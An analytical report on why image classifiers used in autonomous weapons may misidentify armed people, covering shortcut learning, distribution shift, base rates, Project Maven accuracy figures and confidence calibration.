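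All the scenes were flat grassland, but a network could still identify a tank from the grass around it. The height, density and moisture of vegetation change the radar echo, and these properties differed from one vehicle type to another and matched between the training and test images. When Li and colleagues evened out the contrast in brightness between vehicle and ground, the networks relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still used its texture.

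A more varied collection did not remove the problem. Shaya repeated the blanking test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. With only the ground visible, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In scenes absent from training, a network given only the vehicles reached 30.8% accuracy, compared with 22.8% for one given whole images, because the background was causing errors in the second network.

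Shaya also compared two networks that both scored 99.1% on the full MSTAR images, one of which had first trained on many other radar images. On the background alone, this pretrained network scored 79.2% and the other scored 73.3%. Shaya interprets the gap as heavier reliance on the background, but strictly it shows only that the pretrained network was better at extracting information from the background. Under either interpretation, the scores on the full images did not reveal the difference.

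Shaya's paper is a recent single-author preprint, though it reports that other researchers had warned about the ground in MSTAR images as early as 2004. None of this work used camera images or images of people, so a classifier of armed people could depend on the image background either more or less than these networks do.

### Handguns, books and posture

The best evidence on how models recognise people with guns comes from research on security cameras. A distant handgun appears as only a few dark pixels, so several research groups have built models that also use the position of the person's body.

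*Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues, 2025) shows a detector mistaking a student's book for a gun. The basic detector also mistook an infrared thermometer and a mobile phone for firearms. The false alarm over the book disappears when the system also uses the student's posture, but the paper illustrates this with one example and gives no rate for such corrections. The final system was far more accurate than the early ones, but the researchers had also added 9,000 images to the original 500, so posture can't explain the whole gain. Only 50 of the original 500 images were harmless scenes without guns, so a model trained on them would have little chance to learn what a phone looks like in a hand.

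Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues measured the effect of posture more directly by running the same detector with and without posture information. On 300 test images containing 297 handguns, adding posture increased the number of guns found from 219 to 249 and the number of false alarms from 6 to 22. (The counts follow from the percentages in the paper.) The extra guns included one almost completely hidden and another that was only a blur, both held by people in clear shooting stances.

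Adding posture therefore helped the model find 30 more guns, but it also produced 16 more false alarms. The researchers attribute one of the new false alarms to both the object in the person's right hand and the way the person was standing. This looks like the shortcut from the invented example, although here the designers included the cue deliberately. The training images probably made the problem worse because they came from gun films, shooting practice and a video game, where few people stand in a shooting pose without a gun.

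So using posture may prevent a false alarm over a book but cause another over a phone. If a security guard checks each alert, 16 more false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for detecting 30 more guns. If a weapon selects its own targets, each false alarm could be an attack on an unarmed person.

A detector can also find a real gun and assign it to the wrong person. Basit, Munir and colleagues (2020) point out in *Localizing Firearm Carriers by Identifying Human-Object Pairs* that the box around a long, thin rifle may include several people. In a crowd, a simple rule that assigns the gun to whoever overlaps most with its box can pick out a bystander. They instead trained a network on pairs of people and guns, which raised the score on a standard detection measure from 70.6 to 78.5 out of 100. If annotators of a weapon's training images label everyone in such a box "armed", the model may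 learn to flag people for standing near a rifle.

### Finding out what the model learned

To find out what a model responds to, a reviewer can change an image and watch the score.

The simplest check is to hide the object. If someone blanks out the rifle and the score for "armed" stays at 0.95, the model is responding to something else. A large drop is harder to interpret, because a blank patch is unlike anything in the training images. Shaya cites an earlier experiment in which erasing the ground cut a trained MSTAR classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. That drop may be due partly to reliance on the ground and partly to the erasure itself. To address this, Shaya blanked the training images in the same way and checked that the position of the blank square carried little information about the class.

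The reviewer can also keep the person and change the background, replacing the road with a field or a market. Editing software can leave traces around the person's outline, so photographs of the same volunteers in several places are better evidence, though they take longer to collect.

The most informative check, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation, varies one feature at a time in otherwise matching pictures. For models trained on the invented set described earlier, a tester could photograph one man with only a rifle, with only a camouflage jacket, with both, and with neither. The three models below all have a 10% error rate on the ordinary test.

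| Picture | Model that uses clothing only | Model that uses the held object only | Model that uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle, camouflage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Rifle, plain shirt | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| No rifle, camouflage | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No rifle, plain shirt | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Four pictures are enough to tell the models apart here, though a real test would need many more people and places. In the last column, adding only the jacket to the unarmed man in a plain shirt raises the score from 0.01 to 0.50. This is still below the 0.90 threshold, so a tester who records only whether the weapon would attack will wrongly conclude that clothing makes no difference. Testers need to record the scores themselves and try features in combination.

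Developers also need to know what to vary. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that a learned shortcut is hard to identify unless someone has labelled the images for the suspect feature. A developer who never labelled clothing, for example, can't easily check whether it affects the model's output. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that an audit can miss shortcuts that appear only in certain images or move around within the frame.

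Reviewers could also use the method of D'Amour and colleagues and ask the developer for several copies of the model trained with different seeds. If the copies give the same results on ordinary images but different results on the man in the jacket, the training data didn't determine whether clothing should count. Matching results on him would be only mildly reassuring, since all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

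### What heat maps do not prove

Developers often offer a heat map as evidence of what a model uses. The map colours an image according to an estimate of how much each region affected the score, and people tend to describe the bright areas as what the model was "paying attention to". A bright patch over an armed man's hands is less reassuring than it looks, because that region also shows his posture and the ends of his camouflage sleeves, and the map does not separate their effects from the weapon's.

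A heat map also can't highlight something that isn't in the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to identify sheep by an artificial patch that the researchers had added to the training images. When it misclassified a sheep without the patch, the heat map mainly highlighted the sheep, although the missing patch caused the error. If a weapon's model missed a gunman because he wore a plain shirt, a heat map might highlight his rifle.

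A model may also use a shortcut consistently without every map revealing it, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes, so someone who looks at only a handful may miss it. They may also see the cue without recognising it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) gives the example of networks that can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, using features that clinicians generally can't identify.

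Explanation methods also differ in how accurately they show what a model uses. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tested this by planting a shortcut in the training images at four rates. As a model came to depend on the shortcut, a sound method should have given less weight to the real contents of the picture. The paper's own method, which works by hiding those contents, did so on both image collections, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. None of the three versions of a rival method did so reliably. The researchers were testing their own method, but they did check explanations against a known answer, and developers' heat maps are rarely checked this way. Deliberately altered images can mislead both classifiers and explanation methods, and Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, describe a correctly classified truck for which the explanation pointed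 only to the cloudy sky.

Heat maps are more useful for spotting possible problems than for ruling them out. If the map highlights the road behind the man, the reviewer has a good reason to photograph him somewhere else. Even if it highlights his rifle, the reviewer should still remove the rifle and see what happens to the score.

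## How recognition fails in new conditions

A model can pass every check with hidden rifles and swapped jackets and still fail when a commander uses the weapon somewhere else. It applies the same arithmetic to every image, so a foggy picture from a new camera still gets a score, and no step checks whether that picture resembles the training images.

Conditions can change in several ways, and the remedies differ.

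| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Appearance: the same kinds of people and objects look different to the sensor | Developers trained the model on pictures taken at street level in summer, but the weapon films people from overhead, in snow or at dusk |
| Base rate: the share of people in view who are in fact armed | Testers tried the weapon over a front line, but a commander sends it over a market town |
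| Objects: people carry things that were absent from the training images | A surveyor walks past with a tripod on his shoulder |
| Opponents: people behave differently because the weapon is in use | Fighters stop carrying their rifles in the open |

A weapon moved from a desert front to a village in the hills might well meet all of these at once.

### The missile test of 2021

The best-known example of changed appearance is a test of an experimental target recognition program, described in 2021 by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from nearly overhead. Simpson said the program was right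 "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%.

The article calls the change a "subtle tweak", but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which of them caused the failure. Simpson gave no sample size and did not explain what counted as a correct answer. If each new picture had contained four missiles, a program that had learned to look for one could have found exactly one every time and scored 25%. Retellings have also made the result sound more certain than it is. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

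The confidence figure is probably the more useful one, because it shows that an operator who watched only the scores would have had no warning that the program was failing. The program's calibration, or how closely its confidence scores match how often it is right, had broken down along with its accuracy.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot cited in the article, explains that models generally become brittle when too much of their data comes from one vantage point and too little from other angles, distances and conditions. Car makers can film more pedestrians, but a military can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Pictures of people with guns are much easier to find, but the collections described earlier came largely from films, shooting practice and online video, and few would resemble a village road seen from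 a drone.

### Maven's accuracy, then and now

The US military has worked since 2017 on Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. Kraus (2026) calls it arguably the military's most significant AI project. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In the same data, Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

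The figures don't include how well the analysts did in bad weather. If they also fell to about 35%, most of Maven's drop came from the weather, and a better model would have struggled too. If they stayed near 84%, the information was in the pictures and Maven failed to use it. The figures also don't separate objects Maven missed from objects it misidentified, and misidentification is the more dangerous error in a weapon.

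According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, because the background had changed from dry, yellowish earth to dense jungle. The drop is consistent with the models relying on the background, as the radar networks did when they used the ground to recognise vehicles, but a model that ignored the ground could also have trouble finding the outline of a person among leaves. Maven's algorithms also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Whether missing such a tank is an error depends on whether the specification covers all tanks or only those a commander would want to attack, which would rarely include one already destroyed.

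These figures all describe models from 2024 or earlier, and computer vision has improved since. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) handled production of Maven's vision models under a division of work that CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* dates to 2022. NGA's undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes improving the models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no figure and does not make clear whether the models have reached that level. News searches found no newer official accuracy figure, although the Pentagon very probably has one.

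*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the American policy group SCSP, describes computer vision as mature for detecting changes across a wide area and for tracking objects such as vehicles, ships and launchers over time. It attributes the remaining gap to slow institutions. That may be right, and it is a reason to be less confident that the 2021 missile result would recur today. But the claim may not extend to smaller targets or unfamiliar places, because a launcher is many times larger than a rifle, and an analyst comparing today's picture with last week's already knows what the place normally looks like.

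Other recent claims about Maven concern its efficiency, adoption and effect on harm rather than its recognition accuracy. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that a team of 20 people using it had matched or exceeded the performance of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports how widely the Pentagon has adopted it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm, but harm depends on many decisions besides recognition, so this finding doesn't measure accuracy.

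### Weapons in people's hands

Small weapons are hard to detect even in images similar to the training data. *Optimizing Performance of Real-time Detection and Classification for Military Personnel and Weapons* (2024) trained a detector on 4,000 images from YouTube videos and tested it on 1,000 more from the same collection. The improved version found 87% of the people but only 66% of the guns. The paper's formula for "false positive rate" gives the share of guns missed, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would flag an unarmed person.

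For a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations*, Clark (2021) tested recognition software on a small drone intended to warn special operations teams of threats. In a field test at a scout camp in Virginia, the software looked for three people, two of whom carried imitation rifles. It found both rifles from 10 metres. On open gravel it also found them from 15 metres, but at greater distances it found none. The project's goal was to detect weapons from 200 metres.

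The surroundings also mattered. On the gravel, the software found all three people from up to 30 metres away. Among scrub and trees, it found all three from 20 metres, two from 25 and none from 30. Each person counts for a third of the result, so the percentages mean little, but one would expect this difference when shadows and branches break up a person's outline.

Clark had already tried the software in a simulated town. From 20 metres, it found every visible person. But when the simulated drone dropped to 10 metres, the software found none of the six weapons in one part of the town. In another part, it found two of up to 13 weapons and categorised neither correctly. According to the thesis, developers had trained the software on real-world images, so the computer-drawn town was itself an unfamiliar condition. In the field, however, the software found both of the imitation weapons at the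 same distance. Testers should therefore be wary of both good and bad simulator results.

#### How well people do

Some of these failures come from distance, which removes detail from the picture, and not from how a model was trained. Cerreta, Denney and colleagues (2022), in *UAS for Public Safety*, tested human viewers on the same kind of task. They flew a drone near a group of four people, one of whom held a knife, pistol, rifle, shotgun or shovel, and photographed the group from four distances. They took one set of photographs in ordinary colour and another in near-infrared, which is light just beyond what the eye can see. Then 102 people, recruited through two public-safety drone associations, tried to find and name the weapon.

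| Distance | Weapons detected, colour | Weapons detected, near-infrared |
|---|---|---|
| 25 feet (8 m) | 91% | 97% |
| 50 feet (15 m) | 79% | 91% |
| 75 feet (23 m) | 55% | 71% |
| 100 feet (30 m) | 44% | 55% |

These viewers knew what a pistol looks like, and the researchers had just shown them the weapons, but they still missed more than half at 30 metres in colour. More training images would help a model only as far as the pictures still show the difference it needs to learn. The engineers who supported Clark's tests estimated that reliable detection needs about 25 to 35 pixels per metre. The man with the hoe in the earlier example, who is 40 pixels tall in the image, falls below that range, at about 23 pixels per metre if his height is 1.75 metres.

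The near-infrared camera restored some of the missing detail. In colour, viewers found the black pistol against a black sweatshirt only 40% of the time. In near-infrared, the sweatshirt looked white, and they found the pistol 73% of the time. A different camera can therefore help people, but it would be a new condition for a model trained only on colour pictures, and someone would have to retrain and retest it.

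The researchers took only one picture for each combination of object, camera and distance, so a single awkward pose could change the results. For example, viewers found the shovel less often in near-infrared than in colour (71% against 87%), which the researchers attributed to a different viewing angle in the near-infrared set.

How often people mistook a farm tool for a gun cannot be worked out from the study, though this is the figure that matters most for the man with the hoe. The study counts the shovel as a weapon and gives no false-alarm rate for the eight of its 48 pictures that contained no weapon. Its definitions are also inconsistent. Under one of them, calling the shovel a rifle would be a false positive, and the published detection rate excludes false positives.

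A Ukrainian news article, TSN's *Пентагон улучшил свой ИИ для войны*, relays a claim that early Maven algorithms couldn't clearly tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a shopping basket, because the two differed by a few pixels. The claim is plausible, but it is second-hand, and the article gives no count of such errors.

### When fewer people are armed

A model can become less trustworthy even if every picture looks just like the training images. Suppose it finds 90% of armed people and wrongly flags 2% of unarmed people, and these rates never change.

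A model's precision, the share of people it flags as armed who are in fact armed, falls where fewer people are armed, even if it distinguishes armed from unarmed people equally well. Suppose a model flags 90% of armed people and 2% of unarmed people. Over a front line where 500 of every 1,000 people in view are armed, it flags 450 armed people and 10 unarmed people, so its precision is about 98%. Over a market town where 10 of every 1,000 are armed, it flags 9 armed people and about 20 unarmed people, so its precision is about 31%.

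More pictures of the town will fix this only if they make the model better at telling armed people from unarmed people. The commander needs to know the base rate where the weapon will be used, and a test over the front line can't measure that.

American air defences had a problem of this kind in Iraq in 2003, though they did not use learned target recognition. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how US forces deployed Patriot missile batteries expecting heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. A system that mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile would have produced about eight false alarms, nearly as many as there were real attacks.

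On 22 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had identified as an incoming missile, killing both crew members. A changed base rate was part of the cause, but the aircraft's friend-or-foe identification had also failed, and the battery was still waiting for communications equipment to arrive from the United States.

### Objects absent from the training images

A classifier with two labels has to assign every input to one of them. The surveyor's tripod may be unlike anything in the training set, but the model still gives him a score for "armed", and that score can be high.

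Open-set recognition methods let a classifier reject an object as unfamiliar. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) tested several of these methods on pictures of eight types of civilian and military vehicle. They trained the classifier on five types chosen at random and left out the other three. For each test picture, the classifier had to name one of the five known types or answer "unknown".

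In their own method, an ordinary classifier picks the most similar known type, and a separate check trained only for that type then tests whether the vehicle belongs to it. In ordinary camera images from 1,000 metres, the method gave the right answer 91.7% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a simple rule that rejects a vehicle when the classifier's top score is low. From 3,000 metres this advantage almost disappeared, with 81.2% for the method and 79.7% for the rule, and an older method did slightly better than both, at 81.8%.

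This was also a fairly easy test, because the known and unknown vehicles came from the same collection. Safaei and colleagues also tried the method on small photographs of everyday objects. They measured how often a randomly chosen familiar object gets a higher familiarity score than an unfamiliar one. Guessing would achieve 50%, while their method reached 73.6% and the simple rule 67.7%. On the vehicles, with all distances combined, both were above 90%.

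A method that rejects unfamiliar objects as "unknown" would probably have more trouble with people carrying tools than with vehicles. Rejection works best on things that look very different from the targets, such as a man pushing a bicycle. The dangerous unfamiliar objects are those that resemble a rifle, and a hoe on a shoulder may look more like the training pictures of armed people than some real rifles do. Rejection also protects someone only if the weapon holds fire when it labels them "unknown". That would fit the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but the commander would have to accept that the weapon will also not fire on fighters with unusual guns.

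#### A gap between regions

The objects people carry also differ between regions. Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026), in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*, note that public weapon datasets contain few Indian scenes and concentrate on guns and knives, although attackers in India often use iron rods and sticks. They filmed 15 scenes with a phone, took 336 pictures of rods from the footage, and added them to 7,623 existing pictures of guns and knives. Their detector scored 0.92 for guns, 0.79 for knives and 0.75 for rods on a common measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1.

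This student project identifies a gap but doesn't measure its effect on detection. Measuring that would require training a detector on foreign pictures and testing it in India, but Mandal and colleagues trained and tested on the same mixture. They also don't say whether pictures from the same scene appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, the score for rods may be too high.

Their remedy could make a model more likely to label the man with the hoe as armed. Their dataset counts a wooden rod as a weapon, which makes sense for a camera that alerts a guard to a brawl. But a weapon developer who used those pictures to train the label "armed" would teach the model that a man with a stick is armed. A regional collection therefore also needs plenty of pictures of people carrying harmless tools.

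### Opponents who adapt

Opponents, unlike the weather, change their behaviour in response to a weapon's deployment. If fighters learn that a weapon attacks people who carry rifles openly, they have a strong motive to stop doing so. Deploying a weapon can therefore make earlier test results out of date.

Camouflage is the oldest form of this problem. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works for large offensives where the targets aren't hidden. He gave no count to support his estimate, which concerns military targets in general, not people with rifles. But a manufacturer has little reason to understate what such systems can do, and his view from the field is more recent than any of the Maven figures. His company leaves the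 final decision to strike to an operator.

When fighters cover their rifles, the direct result is that the model misses them, but the developers' response may harm civilians. Suppose the developers notice the misses and relabel the training images so that any long, covered object on a shoulder counts as a weapon. The new model will find more hidden rifles, but it will also flag people carrying tent poles, fishing rods or a hoe wrapped in sacking. An investigator who finds a sudden rise in false positives should therefore check whether the manufacturer recently updated the model to counter an enemy tactic.

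Developers can collect images of snow and dusk, but not of a tactic that nobody has tried yet. For new tactics, the useful precaution is to keep checking the weapon's results after it enters service and withdraw it when they get worse.

### How much a rare condition adds

Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of encounters in familiar conditions and in 30% of encounters in snow, and that 10% of all encounters happen in snow. Its overall error rate is

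0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 30% = 0.9% + 3.0% = 3.9%.

In 1,000 encounters the weapon makes 39 errors, 30 of them in the 100 encounters with snow. A tester who never tried it in snow would find only the 9 errors in the other 900 and report an error rate of 1%, about a quarter of the true rate of 3.9%.

A tester who included the right proportion of snow would report an error rate of 3.9%, but this average can also mislead. The model errs 1% of the time on clear days and 30% of the time on snowy days, and encounters in snow cluster on the same days and in the same valleys. A commander deciding whether to launch on a snowy morning therefore needs the 30% rate rather than the average.

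The overall error rate also depends on the forecast of how often it will snow. If snow makes up 30% of encounters instead of 10%, the rate rises to 9.7% without any change in the model. Improving the model's performance in snow would help most. Halving the error in snow lowers the overall rate from 3.9% to 2.4%, while halving the error in familiar conditions lowers it to 3.45%. Developers who test only on familiar pictures will see only the improvement in familiar conditions.

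Maven's 60% is a similar average. If Maven correctly identified 30% of the objects that appeared in bad conditions, it must have identified 67.5% of the rest if those objects made up a fifth of the test, or 90% if they made up half. The published figure fits both cases, so it doesn't show how reliable Maven is in good weather.

### What improves matters

The obvious remedy is to train the software on pictures from the new conditions. This usually helps if the weapon is still visible in them, but the pictures are slow to produce. According to a reviewer of Manson's book, Manson estimates that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images, but Clark's results show that software can perform quite differently on drawn weapons than on physical ones.

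Another approach is to remove what the model shouldn't depend on, such as the background. This helped in Shaya's radar experiments, but the network was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time in unfamiliar scenes.

A drone can also fly closer before anyone decides what a person is carrying. Larry Lewis, an analyst quoted by Brookings, argues that an uncrewed system can wait or approach because losing a machine matters less than making a mistaken attack. In the aerial study, moving from 30 metres to 15 raised human viewers' detection rate in colour from 44% to 79%, a far larger effect than changing the camera had at either distance.

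Newer systems add a vision-language model, which is trained on images paired with text and can describe a picture in words. In Mandal and colleagues' design, when the detector flags a possible weapon, the vision-language model analyses frames from before, during and after the detection, screens out harmless behaviour and writes a report on the rest. Such a model isn't limited to a short list of labels, so it could in principle output "a man carrying a hoe" even if the detector's training set contained no hoes. Using several frames may also reveal a movement that isn't visible in a single frame.

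However, Mandal and colleagues measured only the detector, so their paper contains no evidence about how often the second stage is right. Because the second stage runs after the detector, it can cancel a false alarm but never receives a picture of a person the detector missed. It also works from the same pixels as the detector. If the hoe is a dark line a few pixels wide, a fluent description of it as a rifle would be no better evidence than a score of 0.93, though an operator might find it more convincing.

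## What a confidence score tells and where to set the threshold

The man with the hoe became a target because the model gave him a score of 0.93 and somebody had set the threshold at 0.90. Under some conditions, that score is close to the actual probability that he is armed, but it looks like a 93% chance even when it isn't. The threshold is only as reliable as the match between scores and actual probabilities.

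### From raw numbers to a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each label. A formula called softmax raises *e* to the power of each raw number and divides by the total, which gives scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the raw numbers are 2.6 for "armed" and 0 for "unarmed", the score for "armed" is

e^2.6 / (e^2.6 + e^0) = 13.5 / 14.5 = 0.93.

Training gives us good reason to read a confidence score as a probability. The cross-entropy loss is lowest, on average, when the scores equal the true chances of each label, so training pushes the scores toward those values. But it does so only on the training images. A large network can memorise those, and once it has them all right, training can still lower the loss by moving the scores closer to 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives this as the usual explanation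 for overconfidence. The explanation is incomplete, because some simple classifiers are overconfident even with plenty of data, while some recent network designs are among the best calibrated.

### Measuring calibration

If a model gives ten pictures a score of 0.7 and gets seven of them right, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten. Nobody can check calibration on a single picture of a man, because he is either armed or not. A score of 0.93 means that the model should be right in about 93% of similar cases, so an investigator can't refute it with one wrongful strike.

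Testers usually sort the pictures into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share the model got right. A plot of the two is a reliability diagram. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of pictures in each:

ECE = Σ (pictures in bin / all pictures) × |share right − average score|.

Suppose the model gives 800 pictures an average score of 0.95 and gets 94% of them right, then gives another 200 an average score of 0.70 and gets 55% right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.038, or about 4 percentage points. In the 2021 missile test that *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported, the gap was about 65 points.

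A low ECE can hide calibration errors in different groups that cancel out within a bin. If a model gives 100 people a score of 0.90, and is right about 49 of the 50 with empty hands but only 41 of the 50 carrying tools, the bin looks perfectly calibrated even though the true figure for those with tools is 82%. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a useless model can also be perfectly calibrated. If 5% of people are armed, for example, a model could achieve this by giving everybody a score of 0.05. The paper therefore also uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the scores and the true labels, which penalises uninformative scores as well as misleading ones.

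Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, so a manufacturer has some freedom to choose one that makes its system look good. A reviewer would do better to ask for the reliability diagram, with a separate one for people carrying tools.

### Calibration when conditions change

Developers can correct an overconfident model after training. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the raw numbers by one constant, which developers choose to fit labelled pictures held back from training. With a constant of 2, the hoe's 2.6 becomes 1.3 and its score falls from 0.93 to 0.79. "Armed" is still the top label, so the model's accuracy doesn't change, but the score is now below the threshold and the weapon doesn't fire.

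Ovadia and colleagues tested how well such corrections work when pictures change. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to two standard photo collections. They then measured the ECE of several methods, including an ensemble that averages the outputs of ten networks trained from different random starting weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
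|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On a quarter of the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, the corrected scores were still off by 18 points or more. With every method, calibration worsened as distortion increased, and good calibration on ordinary pictures did not usually carry over to distorted ones. On a separate task, predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling left the scores worse under shift than no correction. Ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But they need about five times as much computing per picture as a single network, and a small drone may not have that capacity.

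Those distortions were artificial and the networks are now old. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or photographs from new locations. Calibration methods designed for such changes were not reliably better than simple ones. Models that started from a large pretrained network were clearly better calibrated in new conditions, and so were ensembles. For a single model, the most effective step was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set, with every label marked as equally likely.

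The textures presumably help by lowering scores in general, which suits unfamiliar conditions but can make a model underconfident in familiar ones. Calibration on familiar pictures did get worse on several tasks. Textures also tended to make ensembles worse, so a developer can't simply combine the remedies and has to choose between them without knowing where a commander will send the weapon.

Recalibrating for the new place would avoid that choice, but it normally requires labelled pictures from there. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that methods meant to work without them overestimate the model's accuracy in the new conditions because they rely on data from the old ones. The paper proposes a replacement, so its claim that these methods "don't work at all" may be overstated. Its explanation is still convincing, since the old data can't show how much harder the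 new pictures are.

The 2026 work also leaves a gap that matters for the label "armed". According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies of shift changed the pictures but not the pattern of human answers. When a majority vote hides annotators' doubts, a score near 1 matches the recorded label but overstates how sure the annotators were.

Accuracy tests won't reveal any of this. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) compared over 500 models and found that accuracy, calibration and the ability to detect unfamiliar input were largely independent of one another. A contract that specifies only accuracy therefore does little to ensure the other two.

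### High scores far from the training data

In the most common kind of network, the score can rise towards 1, rather than drift towards 0.5, as pictures become less like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves why. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a simple linear formula within each. An input that moves away from the training data in almost any direction eventually enters a region that goes on forever, and from there the gap between the raw numbers keeps growing. If a gap of 2.6 doubles to 5.2, the score rises from 0.93 to 0.994, and at 7.8 it is 0.9996.

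The proof doesn't directly cover photographs, because a pixel can't be brighter than white, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. But the researchers also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its average top score was 0.95 on new pictures of those classes, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on random noise. A network that spread its score evenly across the ten classes would give each one 0.10.

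They then trained the network to give even scores on noise. Its average confidence fell to 0.10 on noise and 0.33 on house numbers, but only from 0.764 to 0.761 on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other things. The man with the hoe resembles the training pictures far more than he resembles noise, so this training probably wouldn't lower his score much. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra class prevents arbitrarily high scores far from the training data, but a picture of a man with a hoe on his shoulder isn't far away in that sense.

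### When half the alarms are wrong

Suppose 1,000 people are in view and 50 of them are armed. The model flags 95% of the armed people and 5% of the unarmed. On average, it will flag 47.5 of the 50 armed people and 47.5 of the 950 unarmed people. Its precision is therefore 50%, although it classifies 95% of people correctly.

If conditions then change so that the system flags 80% of the armed and 15% of the unarmed, it flags 40 armed people and 142.5 unarmed ones. Precision falls to about 22%, while overall accuracy falls only from 95% to about 85%.

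The ECE can be low despite the same problem, because testers usually calculate it over all the verdicts together. Suppose the 95 people flagged as armed in the first case have an average score of 0.95. Only half of those verdicts are right, so the average score is 45 percentage points too high. But they make up only 95 of the 1,000 verdicts, so if the "unarmed" verdicts are well calibrated, the ECE is 0.095 × 0.45, or about 0.04. Testers need to measure calibration for the "armed" verdicts separately.

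A change in the base rate can also make an accurate score wrong. Suppose the developers calibrated the model on pictures in which half the people were armed, and among those who scored 0.93, there were 93 armed people for every 7 unarmed. In a crowd where 5% are armed, there are 19 unarmed people for each armed one. If armed and unarmed people look as they did in the calibration pictures, there will now be 133 unarmed people (7 × 19) for every 93 armed people with that score. The chance that someone who scores 0.93 is armed falls to 93 in 226, or 41%. Correcting the score is easy, but it requires knowing the base rate in the new place.

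### A threshold implies a price

Let *p* be the probability that a person is armed, C_FP the cost of attacking an unarmed person, and C_FN the cost of letting an armed one go. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which gives p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrongful killing is 99 times as bad as a missed fighter, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. The formula can also be used to find the ratio that a threshold implies. The weapon that attacked the man with the hoe had a threshold of 0.90, which implies that his death was nine times as bad as a missed fighter. Perhaps an engineer picked 0.90 because it gave good test results and never considered how bad one error was relative to the other, but the weapon still applies that ratio.

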